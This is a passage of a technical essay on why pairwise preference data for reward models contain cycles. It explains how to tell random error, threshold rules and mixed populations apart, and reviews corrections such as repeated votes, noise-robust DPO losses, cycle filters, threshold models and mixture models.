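The negative result has an exception when a population contains exactly two Bradley-Terry groups and there are at least five options. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove that the exact pairwise shares then almost always determine the groups' sizes and scores. Four options are too few because they give only six shares for seven unknowns. The unknowns are the groups' relative size and three scores per group, since adding a constant to all of a group's scores changes nothing and one score can therefore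 be fixed. Five options give ten shares for nine unknowns. The result does not cover special cases such as the two equal and opposite groups.

This exception assumes that there are two groups, so it cannot identify the source of a cycle. The person choosing between flats could produce the same shares by comparing two attributes, and the learner would then output the size and scores of two groups that do not exist.

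Another solution is to collect several comparisons from each person. Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied pairwise choices reveal a person's own preferences, but the number required grows with the number of features that might matter. A complete ranking from each person also contains much more information than one vote. According to Fang and colleagues, full rankings of ten options are enough to recover up to 24 groups, apart from special cases, if each group follows the standard extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings.

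### A design that separates the sources

An analyst who wants to explain a cycle can avoid most of these problems by collecting three kinds of data:

1. The same person judges the same pair more than once, which measures error.
2. That person judges all three pairs in a triple, again with repeats, which shows whether she has a cycle of her own.
3. Several people judge the same triples, which shows whether a cycle appears only when their votes are pooled.

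Six votes from each person are enough to begin with, if each person judges all three pairs in one sitting and again on another day. The table shows what to expect from four populations whose members don't remember their earlier answers.

| Population | Disagree with themselves | Disagree with each other | Cycle in one round | Same cycle in both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares a ranking and is right 70% of the time | 42% | 42% | 21% | 3% |
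| Everyone shares a threshold rule that gives a cycle, with 10% slips | 18% | 18% | 73% | 53% |
| Three equal groups rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, with 10% slips | 18% | 46% | 9% | 0.7% |
| Everyone's ranking changes at random between these three from day to day | 44% | 44% | 0% | 0% |

The first two columns give rates for pairs and the last two for triples. People disagree with each other much more than with themselves only in the population made up of three groups, and they often repeat the same cycle only when they follow the threshold rule. Out of 50 people, about 27 would repeat the cycle if they followed the threshold rule, but only one or two would if they were noisy judges with a shared ranking. A population can also combine these patterns. For example, people who follow different threshold rules will repeat their own cycles and disagree with each other.

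People whose rankings change from day to day resemble noisy judges in the first two columns, because both groups disagree with themselves as often as with each other. But people with changing rankings never produce a cycle within a sitting. Their answers form cycles only if an analyst combines different days, as the student did with his adviser's choices of meeting place. A noisy judge with a fixed ranking is just as likely to produce a cycle whether the answers come from one day or three.

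If both rounds took place on the same day, these people would never reverse an answer but would still disagree with each other 44 per cent of the time, so they would look like three stable groups. The second round therefore has to take place on another day. A third round, within the first sitting, would separate momentary noise from a change of ranking. Applying the repeat-vote formula to days instead of people measures that change. The adviser's answers differ 44 per cent of the time between randomly chosen days and never within a day, so her stable component within days is 0.89, the highest value that a two-to-one split allows.

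The order of the questions can also affect how many cycles appear within a sitting. In an example from Rubinstein and Segal, a judge who remembers only her latest valuations values A at 3 or 0 with equal probability, B always at 2 and C always at 1. If she compares A with B, then B with C, then C with A, she produces a cycle 25 per cent of the time, because she draws a new value for A for the last comparison. If she compares B with C, then C with A, then A with B, she never produces one, because she uses the same value for A both times. Varying the order between people keeps a single order from hiding the cycles.

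A large project needs to collect only some of its votes this way. Saravanan and colleagues suggest using ordinary anonymous votes for most of the data and repeated votes for a smaller sample. If the analyst picks triples for the sample because earlier votes on them formed cycles, she should test them only on new votes, since some of those cycles will have arisen by chance.

### Which public data sets keep the necessary information

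Few public data sets allow even a comparison between people. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined four collections of human judgements about language models' answers. MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts, and records each person's judgement. MT-Bench has 3,355 human votes, and both its creators and recruited experts judged some of the same items. In PRISM, only one person judged each conversation. HelpSteer2 contains only combined scores for each answer, without annotator identities or pairwise comparisons.

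In MultiPref, the two experts gave different labels to an item half the time. Jha also looked at the 2,885 comparisons in which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners in 9.2 per cent of these. Random error could produce a similar figure, so this result doesn't establish that experts and crowdworkers want different things. If all four annotators shared the same preference and each erred 20 per cent of the time, the two pairs would choose opposite winners in 11 per cent of such comparisons, leaving ties aside. Each of the four votes on an item comes from a different person, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement is noise.

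Zhu and colleagues came closer to the required design by having each designer compare every pair, but the released data can't be used to identify individual designers' cycles. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds that even minimal information about annotators can improve how well a language model serves people with different preferences, so it is worth storing an anonymous identifier with every vote.

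## Correcting for random error

If random error causes the cycles, there is a true ranking, and the aim is to recover it. Doing so requires extra evidence about which votes are wrong. This evidence can come from more votes on the same pair, votes on other pairs, the annotators' records, or a small set of carefully checked answers.

### More votes on the same pair

The simplest correction is to ask about each pair several times and take the majority. If each vote is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the majority is right 95 per cent of the time after about

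$$n \approx \frac{2.7\,p(1-p)}{(p-\tfrac12)^2}$$

votes. A pair with $p = 0.7$ needs about 15 votes, and a pair with $p = 0.55$ needs about 270. Each time $p$ moves half as far from one half, the number of votes needed roughly quadruples.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that each comparison by their trained annotators cost between $0.10 and $0.70, so 15 votes would cost between $1.50 and $10.50, and 270 votes between $27 and $189. Collecting 15 votes on every pair of 20 options takes 2,850 votes, and if $p = 0.7$ for every pair, about ten of the 190 majorities will still be wrong. Getting all 190 right with 95 per cent confidence takes about 70 votes per pair, or about 13,000 in total.

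An analyst can save votes by stopping as soon as one option leads by a fixed number. With $p = 0.7$, stopping at a lead of four gives the right answer 97 per cent of the time after an average of nine votes. With $p = 0.55$, this rule gives the right answer only 69 per cent of the time. Reaching 95 per cent at that $p$ requires a lead of 15, which takes about 136 votes on average.

Close pairs are worth this effort only if something depends on their order, such as a prize or a place on a shortlist. Someone who wants the best of 20 options doesn't need to know whether the eleventh beats the twelfth. Even a mistake between the top two matters little if the judge prefers the better one only 55 per cent of the time.

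### Votes on other pairs

Votes between A and C and between C and B also provide information about A versus B. If a judge votes once on each of the 190 pairs among 20 options with similar scores, fitting a Bradley-Terry model estimates the gap between any two options about as precisely as ten direct votes would. The direct vote counts as one of the ten, and each of the 18 other options adds the equivalent of half a vote, because it links the two options through two noisy comparisons instead of one.

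Getting a full ranking therefore takes fewer votes when they are spread across all pairs, while settling one close pair takes fewer when they all go to that pair. For a pair with $p = 0.55$, 270 direct votes settle the order as reliably as 27 votes on every pair, which would take 5,130 votes.

Making fewer comparisons works only if the model is roughly right. Suppose a judge's true ranking is ABCD and she is right 90 per cent of the time on every pair, however far apart the options are. If she compares only A with D, B with C, and C with D, the model adds B's lead over C to C's lead over D. This puts B further above D than A is, so the model wrongly ranks B above A. Comparing every pair equally often prevents this mistake, because the model then ranks the options by total wins.

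### Weighting annotators by reliability

If annotators differ in accuracy, their votes should not count equally. If an annotator reverses the true order with probability $r$, her vote for A multiplies the odds that A is better by $(1-r)/r$. This factor is 9 if she errs 10 per cent of the time, 2.3 if she errs 30 per cent of the time and 1 if she votes at random. One annotator with a 10 per cent error rate therefore outweighs two with a 30 per cent rate, but not three.

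*Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2018) estimates these error rates and the true order together. Its algorithm starts with random guesses. It uses the annotators' votes, the current error rates and the options' features to estimate which option is better in each pair, then re-estimates each annotator's error rate from how often she disagrees with those estimates. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Because the votes shape the estimated order, an annotator who makes the same mistake as many others can look reliable.

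Repeated questions measure an annotator's consistency without comparing their answers with anyone else's. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate, because an annotator who errs 10 per cent of the time could easily reverse anywhere from one to seven answers. That is usually enough to distinguish this annotator from one who answers at random, but not from one who errs twice as often.

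Removing the annotators who do badly on such a check may not make the rest trustworthy. Ghafouri and colleagues found no clear division between good and bad annotators among 100 people who rated how harmful various prompts to an AI system were. For each person, they compared how much the ratings varied within a topic with how much they would vary if the prompts were grouped at random. Inconsistency differed by degree, and personal characteristics predicted almost none of it.

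Any cut-off is therefore somewhat arbitrary, and it can change the results. On a 100-point scale, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The consistency measure also treats some real judgements as inconsistency, since prompts on the same topic can differ in how harmful they are. Weighting annotators by consistency avoids a sharp cut-off, but it is still unclear whether weighting or filtering improves reward models.

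### Training losses that allow for wrong labels

A learner can also allow for errors during training. It adjusts its scores to reduce a loss, which measures how badly its predictions fit the votes. For a vote for A over B, the usual Bradley-Terry loss is $L(A,B) = -\log P(A \text{ over } B)$. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every vote has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being reversed, and replace this loss with

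$$\hat{L}(A,B) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(A,B) - \varepsilon\,L(B,A)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The method is designed for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but it also works for reward models.

Suppose the correct vote is A over B. A share $1-\varepsilon$ of the recorded votes favours A and a share $\varepsilon$ favours B. When the weighted loss is averaged over both kinds of vote, the $L(B,A)$ terms cancel, leaving $L(A,B)$, the loss for the correct vote. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the loss for each recorded vote gets a weight of 1.125 and the loss for the opposite vote a weight of −0.125.

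An older method, the conservative loss, adds $\varepsilon L(B,A)$ instead of subtracting it and doesn't divide by $1-2\varepsilon$. The table shows the chance of A winning that a learner predicts with each loss when A has won 70 per cent of many votes and the learner can fit the pair freely.

| Assumed error rate $\varepsilon$ | Conservative loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 70% |
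| 10% | 66% | 75% |
| 20% | 62% | 83% |
| 30% | 58% | 100% |

The conservative loss makes the learner more cautious, while the corrected loss is designed to undo the errors. If the assumed error rate is too high, the corrected loss exaggerates preferences. At an assumed rate of 30 per cent, it treats every vote for B as a mistake, so the gap in scores grows without limit. Neither loss changes which option is ahead on this pair.

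The Bradley-Terry model already allows for errors between close options, so $\varepsilon$ should cover only additional mistakes, such as misclicks, that occur even when one option is clearly better. The error rate estimated from reversed answers includes both kinds and is usually too high to use as $\varepsilon$. The rate at which annotators choose a clearly worse option is a better guide. Chowdhury and colleagues instead try several values and see which works best on held-out data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a range of 5 to 20 per cent for most real annotation.

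The correction can't restore the information that errors destroy. Chowdhury and colleagues' upper bound on the learner's error grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the votes. The same guarantee therefore takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many votes as it would without errors, which is 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10 per cent, 2.8 times at 20 per cent and 25 times at 40 per cent.

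In their experiments, which reversed some labels at random, the corrected loss held up better than ordinary DPO or the conservative loss. But random errors often do limited damage even without a correction, because large data sets contain many similar comparisons and the errors partly cancel out. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), making half of the training labels arbitrary reduced a reward model's average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench only from 84 to 76 per cent.

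Real errors are rarely so evenly spread. Annotators seldom miss an answer that breaks an instruction, but they often disagree about two reasonable answers. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore uses a loss with a separate error rate for each comparison. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, point out that noisy labels alone generally aren't enough to identify such rates. They add a small set of clean labels, which could come from expert checks or repeated annotation. They then adjust the estimated error rates until the corrected labels match the clean ones on similar examples. Their method outperformed other noise corrections, though they developed it for ratings of single answers, not comparisons.

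A correction for random error can do harm when the errors follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed labels depending on the length of the answers. When at least 20 per cent were reversed, a loss designed to handle noise did worse than ordinary DPO.

### Removing or reversing votes that create cycles

Another approach is to look for errors in the cycles themselves. With only three options, this is little better than guessing. Suppose a judge who is right 90 per cent of the time votes once on each pair and produces a cycle. If nothing else is known about the options, each vote has a 37 per cent chance of being wrong. Removing one at random therefore discards a correct vote 63 per cent of the time, and reversing one at random creates an error just as often. Reversing a vote makes sense only if it is more likely to be wrong than right.

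With more options, the other votes help locate the error. In the earlier example, where the judge's ranking is ABCDE, removing her one wrong vote, E over A, would break all three cycles. But a lone mistake between neighbouring options creates no cycle, so a filter can't find it.

*Voting with the Graph* describes a filter of this kind, called Topological Consensus Rewards, for training language models. The model being trained writes several answers to a prompt, and another language model compares every pair. The filter then works in three steps:

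1. It builds an order by placing undefeated answers at the front and answers without a win at the back. When there are none of either, it picks the answer with the most wins minus losses.
2. It removes every vote that contradicts this order.
3. It rewards each answer with its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

The table compares the trained model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, under this filter and under other ways of handling the same kind of votes. Each win rate is an average over five training runs. Before training, the win rate was 49.1 per cent.

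| Treatment of the votes | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Keep them all and count wins | 51.6% |
| Remove a random vote from each cycle | 51.6% |
| Reverse a random vote in each cycle | 51.0% |
| Fit Bradley-Terry scores | 51.5% |
| Fit scores by least squares | 52.5% |
| Consistency filter | 52.9% |

The filter scored highest, but its lead of 1.3 points over counting wins is only slightly larger than the standard deviation between runs, about one point. Least-squares scores did almost as well without removing any votes. A large gain would be surprising, because the filter changes nothing unless a set of answers contains a cycle, and on a benchmark with four answers per prompt, the judge produced a cycle in only 6.7 per cent of sets.

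In simulations with 8 to 12 options, 85 per cent of the votes that the filter removed were errors, compared with 20 per cent of all votes. These simulations assumed a true ranking and independent errors, so they don't test whether cycles in real data are errors. The paper explicitly assumes that cycles come mainly from random error, and acknowledges that the filter may remove valid votes if the preferences are really cyclic.

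Skywork-Reward-V2 is a set of reward models trained on 26 million comparisons selected from a pool of 40 million. Liu and colleagues expected cycles to be concentrated among near-ties, subjective questions and disagreements between groups of annotators. They dealt with these regions in three ways:

- Language models labelled comparisons by how objective and how controversial they were. About three-quarters were objective, and a similar share caused little controversy.
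- The researchers repeatedly trained a reward model, found the human-checked comparisons that it got wrong, and had language models relabel similar ones using human-checked examples.
- They trained a second reward model only on human-checked comparisons. In the large automatic stage, they kept labels that agreed with this model and with either the first reward model or the language model judges.

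The last rule removes cycles whatever their cause, because labels that all agree with one set of scores can't form a cycle. So the absence of cycles among those labels isn't evidence that the original cycles were errors.

Liu and colleagues also reversed labels in the discarded pool and added them to the training data for an experimental model. The model averaged 88.6 across seven benchmarks with these labels and 85.8 without them. Reward models trained on checked labels guided the reversals, whereas the Arena-Hard test reversed a random vote in each cycle, which may explain why reversal worked here and not in that test. The researchers did not verify the reversed labels further, so some may be wrong.

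### Signs that a correction has worked

Any filter that removes cycles will reduce their number, whether or not they came from random error, so an analyst has to test the correction on fresh votes. Suppose she collects 15 votes on each pair from a judge with $p = 0.7$. The majorities should form cycles in about 5 per cent of triples, down from 21 per cent with single votes. If she collects another 15 votes per pair, only about one in 23 of those cycles should return in the same direction. If many more return, the pairs may be closer than she assumed, or the cycles may not come from random error. Collecting more votes helps to separate these explanations, as the earlier table of votes per pair showed.

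The corrected ranking should also predict held-out votes better than the uncorrected one. The held-out votes must remain unfiltered, because removing the ones that fit poorly would make any ranking look more accurate. These votes also contain errors, so if the judge is right 70 per cent of the time, even the true ranking will predict only about 70 per cent of her individual votes.

Neither check detects errors that all annotators share. If everyone favours longer answers, their votes may fit a ranking by length that has no cycles and predicts new votes well. More votes only make that ranking look more certain. Detecting the mistake requires checking answers against something other than opinion. Liu and colleagues' annotators used search engines to check facts and had language models run code. Their labels raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 points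 for labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers.

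## Correcting for attribute-by-attribute comparison

The employer who ignores IQ gaps of up to 3 points has cyclic preferences because of how he compares applicants, so more votes will not remove the cycle. Before choosing a method, an analyst has to decide whether the cycle is a mistake the employer would want to correct or whether his rule is simply what he prefers.

### Whether the cycle is a mistake

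The employer's reason for the threshold suggests that it is a mistake. He ignores small gaps because the scores are unreliable, but that is a reason to give every IQ point less weight, not to ignore the first three. If IQs and measurement errors both follow bell curves, the best estimate of the true difference behind a 6-point gap is exactly twice the estimate for a 3-point gap. An employer who traded expected intelligence against experience at a fixed rate would therefore rank applicants without cycles.

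The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. Suppose a traveller prefers hotel A to B, B to C and C to A, and has booked A. An agent offers to swap A for C, then C for B, and finally B for A if she pays a small fee. She prefers what she gets each time, so she accepts all three offers and ends up with her original booking, having paid the fee.

She can escape if she knows about the offers in advance. She can see that she would accept the last one, so taking B would really mean paying to get A back. She prefers C to that, so she stops at C. But Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a version that foresight doesn't stop. The agent makes these offers in order, and the dealing ends as soon as she accepts one:

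1. Keep A and pay a small fee.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

She would accept the third offer, because she prefers C to A. She would accept the second, because refusing it would leave her with C, and she prefers B. She would accept the first, because refusing it would leave her with B, and she prefers A even after the fee. She therefore pays at the first offer to keep A, which she could have kept for free.

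She could still avoid the fee by resolving to refuse all three offers and keeping that resolution, even though she would want C when the third offer came. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, accepts that nobody can exploit such a person, but argues that rationality does not require this kind of resolve. He also questions whether being exploitable proves someone is irrational.

Even if the money pump proves that her preferences are irrational, it doesn't show which one she should change. Reversing any of the three would stop the pump, so a learner still needs more information from her to correct her preferences.

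The case for respecting the rule is stronger when the threshold is part of what the person cares about. In an example from Gustafsson, someone can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in coffee, or between two and three, and prefers less sugar when the taste is the same. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. Gustafsson considers her preferences irrational, but unlike the employer, she has not misjudged anything. Measuring the sugar more accurately would not change how the coffee tastes to her.

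One student in Tversky's applicant study supported both views. When he saw his own cycles, he said he must have made a mistake. But when Tversky explained the threshold rule, he called it "a reasonable way to make choices" and said he had probably made some decisions that way. Most of Tversky's participants said that people's preferences should be transitive. A person can therefore approve of both transitivity and a rule that violates it, at least until a case forces a choice between them.

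### What people do when they see the conflict

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) confronted people with such cases. Their 110 participants, mostly students, first decided whether to let various rules make choices for them, with real money at stake. Under the transitivity rule, someone who chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C. Most participants (83 per cent) accepted this rule, while only 11 per cent accepted the opposite rule, which would give them C.

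The participants then chose between lotteries, and 43 per cent of those who had accepted the transitivity rule broke it at least once. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the rule next to the choices that broke it and let them change either, both or neither. There were 41 such violations:

| Response | Share of violations |
|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 66% |
| Left everything as it was | 17% |
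| Dropped the rule and kept the choices | 5% |
| Made other changes | 12% |

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data for all six rules in the study. They found that people revised their choices to fit the standard rule more often than to fit its opposite for only two of the rules, transitivity and one other. Their own experiment, with 451 new participants, tested the other rule, so the evidence on transitivity still rests on those 41 violations.

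Some of these violations were probably random errors. Of the participants who wanted to choose consistently when a question was repeated, 46 per cent failed at least once. Someone who corrects a slip isn't giving up a threshold rule, so the 66 per cent figure may overstate how many people would abandon a lasting cycle.

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) reports that critics think this design exaggerates the appeal of such rules. It also cites experiments by Humphrey and Kruse in which people often kept choices that broke a rule because they considered those choices reasonable. But Humphrey and Kruse's 2024 study concerned a rule about mixing lotteries, not transitivity.

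Most people would probably want to remove their cycles, but it isn't reasonable to remove them without asking. If nobody can ask, it is safer to keep the cycle in the model, because a learner can always derive a ranking later but can't recover a cycle it has discarded.

### Changing the question

If the person wants a ranking, the analyst can ask questions that make them weigh the attributes against each other. One option is to show each applicant alone and ask for a rating. Tversky expected showing applicants alone to encourage overall judgements, but did not test this. Ratings always produce a ranking, possibly with ties, so the absence of cycles does not prove that the ratings reflect what the person wants.

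The analyst can also ask for a separate judgement on each attribute and combine the answers. This prevents the person from skipping an attribute, but the analyst still needs to know how much each one counts. The employer's cycle shows exactly where he contradicts himself:

- He prefers A to B, so two years of experience outweigh 3 IQ points, which makes a year worth more than 1.5 points.
- He prefers C to A, so 6 IQ points outweigh four years of experience, which makes a year worth less than 1.5 points.

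The analyst can therefore ask him directly whether a year of experience is worth more or less than 1.5 IQ points. If he says more, the ranking is A, B, C, and if he says less, it is C, B, A. She should ask about small and large gaps, for example how many points would make up for two years and how many for four. If the second answer isn't twice the first, his exchange rate depends on the size of the gap, and he may still have a cycle.

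A third approach is to show the person the cycle and invite a revision, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, use a similar procedure to measure attitudes to risk, because people's first answers may contain mistakes. The wording should be neutral, and people should be free to leave the cycle alone. Each person should also see only a few cycles. In one version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity but 65 per cent at the last, probably because they were tired.

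A revision may remove the cycle from one triple without changing how the person chooses. The analyst should therefore test the new trade-off on different options, where someone who still uses the threshold will produce new cycles.

When nobody can question the person again, a model may be able to infer their trade-offs. In *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, Bower and Balzano (2020) assume that people compare two options only on the attributes that differ most, but would use every attribute if they could rank all the options at once. Their model estimates the weight of each attribute from the pairwise comparisons, then ranks the options using all the attributes.

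Suppose May's three marriage partners score 3, 2 or 1 on each attribute, and a judge compares each pair only on the attribute where they differ most. She prefers B to A for beauty, C to B for wealth and A to C for intelligence. If intelligence has a weight of 1.2 and the other attributes 1, she makes these choices 88, 88 and 92 per cent of the time. From these shares the model can recover the weights and the ranking A, B, C. But the ranking depends entirely on the difference between 88 and 92 per cent, which takes more than 500 votes on each pair to detect reliably.

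### Estimating a threshold

An analyst who decides to respect the rule needs to estimate the threshold. One student's answers illustrate Tversky's procedure. The student judged all 45 pairs of ten applicants, whose ability scores ran from 63 to 90 in steps of 3 percentile points.

| Gap in ability | Pairs | Chose the less able | Less able chosen, this gap or smaller | More able chosen, this gap or larger | Total |
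|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 22 | 29 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 | 13 | 20 | 33 |
| 9 | 7 | 4 | 17 | 18 | 35 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 19 | 15 | 34 |
| 15 | 5 | 2 | 21 | 11 | 32 |
| 18 | 4 | 1 | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| 21 | 3 | 1 | 23 | 5 | 28 |
| 24 | 2 | 0 | 23 | 3 | 26 |
| 27 | 1 | 0 | 23 | 1 | 24 |

Tversky's estimate of 9 points for the threshold is not precise. A rule that ignores gaps of up to 9 points predicts the most choices, 32 of the 45, but a threshold of 6 predicts 31 and a threshold of 12 predicts 30. Asking more questions with gaps between 6 and 12 points would narrow the range, while more questions about the widest gaps would add little.

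Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, developed a learner that estimates the thresholds, the attributes and their order of importance together. It gives each option $x$ a score $r_i(x)$ on each attribute $i$. The chance that the person considers $x$ clearly better than $y$ on that attribute is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i\left(r_i(x) - r_i(y) - \varepsilon_i\right)}}$$

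Here $\varepsilon_i$ is the threshold and $\alpha_i$ determines how sharply the person's judgement changes around it. If neither option is clearly better, the person moves on to the next attribute. When a rule of this kind generated the preferences in a simulation of cancer treatment, the learner predicted 92 per cent of new choices correctly, and a learner with a single score predicted 89 per cent.

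Hüyük and colleagues also applied it to about 2.5 million comparisons implied by US decisions about who should receive a donated liver. They estimated that if two patients' need differs by more than about 65 days of expected survival without a transplant, the one in greater need gets the liver, however much more the other would benefit. With a single score, a large enough benefit could always outweigh need. The threshold reflects the combined choices of officials, who offer livers to the sickest patients first, and clinicians, who can then decline them, so it may not match any individual's rule.

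### Splitting a table into scores and a cycle

An analyst who doesn't know the rule can still keep the cycle by adding a cyclic part to the usual scores. The calculation uses the log-odds of each vote share. For example, A might beat B with 75 per cent of the votes, B might beat C with 75 per cent, and C might beat A with 60 per cent.

| Comparison | Share | Log-odds | Part from scores | Cyclic part |
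|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 1.10 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| B over C | 75% | 1.10 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| C over A | 60% | 0.41 | −0.46 | 0.87 |

The log-odds add up to 2.60, whereas scores alone would make them add up to zero. Dividing the total by three gives the cyclic part of each comparison, 0.87, and subtracting it leaves the part that scores can explain. The scores are 0.23 for A, 0 for B and −0.23 for C. A scores 0.46 higher than C, but C wins their comparison because the cyclic part is larger than that gap.

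Fitting the Bradley-Terry model directly to the same table, with equal votes on each pair, gives gaps of 0.20 between neighbouring scores instead of 0.23. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* explains that the gaps differ because the standard fit matches probabilities, while the split works on log-odds.

With three options, the split reproduces any table exactly, including its random errors. Larger tables have the same problem. With 20 options, the scores need 19 numbers and the cyclic part needs 171, for a total of 190, which is also the number of pairs. To reduce this problem, the *Covariate-Assisted* model pulls the cyclic part towards zero unless the votes clearly support it. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* instead sorts the pairs into a few groups and gives every pair in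 a group the same cyclic adjustment.

Attributes can help explain the cyclic part, but only if they describe the pair rather than each option separately. Differences in IQ always add up to zero round a cycle, so they can't explain one. But suppose a variable is 1 if the first applicant leads by more than 3 IQ points, −1 if he trails by more than 3, and 0 otherwise. For the employer's three applicants, its values add up to 1 round the cycle. A model that includes this variable can also predict cycles among applicants the employer hasn't seen.

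### Choosing from a cyclic set

A learner may have to recommend one option from a cycle, but it can't pick an unbeaten option because there isn't one. Gustafsson uses a weaker rule, which rejects an option only if a second option beats it and also beats everything the first one beats. This rule rejects paying a needless fee for hotel A, but allows A, B and C. *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones* proposes changing as few preferences as possible to obtain a ranking. But in a cycle of three, reversing any one preference gives a ranking, so this method doesn't determine which option to recommend either.

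If possible, the learner should show the person all three options together and ask for a favourite, since that is the decision they face. Otherwise it can use the vote shares. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, suggest scoring each option by its average strength against the others in a chosen set. In the table above, A wins 75 per cent of its votes against B and 40 per cent against C, averaging 57.5 per cent. B averages 50 per cent and C 42.5 per cent, so the learner would recommend A.

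That recommendation depends on B being available. If only A and C are left, C wins with 60 per cent. The learner should therefore calculate the averages from only the options available to the person. Once it has acted on a recommendation, it should not pay to switch because of a single pairwise preference, or it could be used as a money pump at the person's expense.

For tasks that don't require a single winner, the *Covariate-Assisted* model can also rank groups of options without ordering the options inside each group, or produce a diagram of only the preferences that the votes strongly support.

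### When these corrections fail

The analyst may choose the wrong attributes. Tversky pointed out that one employer may judge applicants on intelligence and experience while another judges them on competence and sociability. A threshold fitted to the wrong attribute may describe past choices fairly well but fail on new ones. Learning the attributes from choices reduces this risk, but only if the data include what the person noticed. In the liver study, Hüyük and colleagues supplied only benefit and need, so their learner could not have discovered a third consideration.

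Few people answer enough questions for a precise estimate. With 20 votes on each pair in the three-option table, the cyclic part of 0.87 has a margin of error of about ±0.56. Tversky recommended repeating comparisons of a few well-chosen options many times instead of comparing many options a few times. Pooling votes from several people gives more votes, but it mixes people with different thresholds.

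Models for large tables need fewer votes because they assume that the cycles follow a few common patterns, but they still need a lot of data. In Lee and Chen's analysis, comparing each option with four times as many others only halves the upper bound on the average squared error, and no method can improve on that rate in general.

Attribute ratings may also come from different sets of options. Suppose one group rates some applicants on intelligence, and another group rates different applicants on experience. Even if every rating is accurate, the ratings don't show how much experience makes up for a given lack of intelligence. To learn that, the analyst needs to see people choose between applicants whose intelligence and experience are both known.

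Even complete ratings can fail to reveal the trade-off if the attributes always change together. Bower and Balzano prove that their model can recover the weights only if the differences people use vary in as many independent ways as there are attributes. Among the employer's three applicants, every 3 extra IQ points come with two fewer years of experience. If he used both attributes in every comparison, his choices would show whether 3 points outweigh two years, but not the weight of either attribute. Tversky's applicants had the same pattern, which helps expose a threshold but makes trade-offs hard to measure. Adding applicants who differ on only one attribute, or by other combinations of IQ and experience, would solve the problem.

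## Correcting for a mixed population

When a cycle comes from pooling people whose individual preferences are consistent, every vote can be correct, so there is no error to remove. An analyst can either predict each person's choices separately or combine their preferences by an openly stated rule. Suppose 40 per cent of a population ranks three options ABC, 35 per cent BCA and 25 per cent CAB. Then 65 per cent prefer A to B, 75 per cent prefer B to C, and 60 per cent prefer C to A.

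Keeping different people's votes separate makes predictions much more accurate. If a learner fits one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's votes, with the same number of votes on each pair, the model ranks the options B, A, C. Nobody in the population holds that ranking, and it predicts only 50 per cent of individual votes correctly. Predicting the majority's choice on each pair would be right 67 per cent of the time, and predicting from each voter's own ranking would always be right.

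### Preference models for individuals and groups

The most direct method is to fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each person's votes. With 20 options this means estimating 19 score differences per person, and few people answer enough questions for that. A hierarchical model needs fewer votes per person because it treats each person's score for an option as the population average plus a personal deviation, which stays near zero unless that person's votes support a larger one. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which collected clinicians' judgements about mental healthcare, uses a hierarchical Bradley-Terry model to smooth the labels while keeping differences between annotators.

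Other methods assume that tastes vary in a few common ways. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe methods that give each user her own weights on a shared set of reward components. If the only components were brevity and warmth, the learner could estimate each person's two weights from a handful of comparisons.

If the analyst knows which group each person belongs to, she can fit one model per group. If not, she can use a mixture model, which estimates the groups and their preferences together:

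1. It starts with a guess at each group's size and scores.
2. For each person, it calculates the probability that she belongs to each group, given her votes.
3. It refits each group's scores, counting every vote in proportion to the probability that the voter belongs to that group. The average of these probabilities becomes the group's new size.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle.

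This procedure is called expectation-maximization, and Raheja and Pochhi mention a version that trains language models directly on comparisons. If group $h$ makes up a share $w_h$ of the population and would cast vote $v$ with probability $P_h(v)$, the second step uses

$$P(h \mid \text{votes}) = \frac{w_h \prod_v P_h(v)}{\sum_g w_g \prod_v P_g(v)}$$

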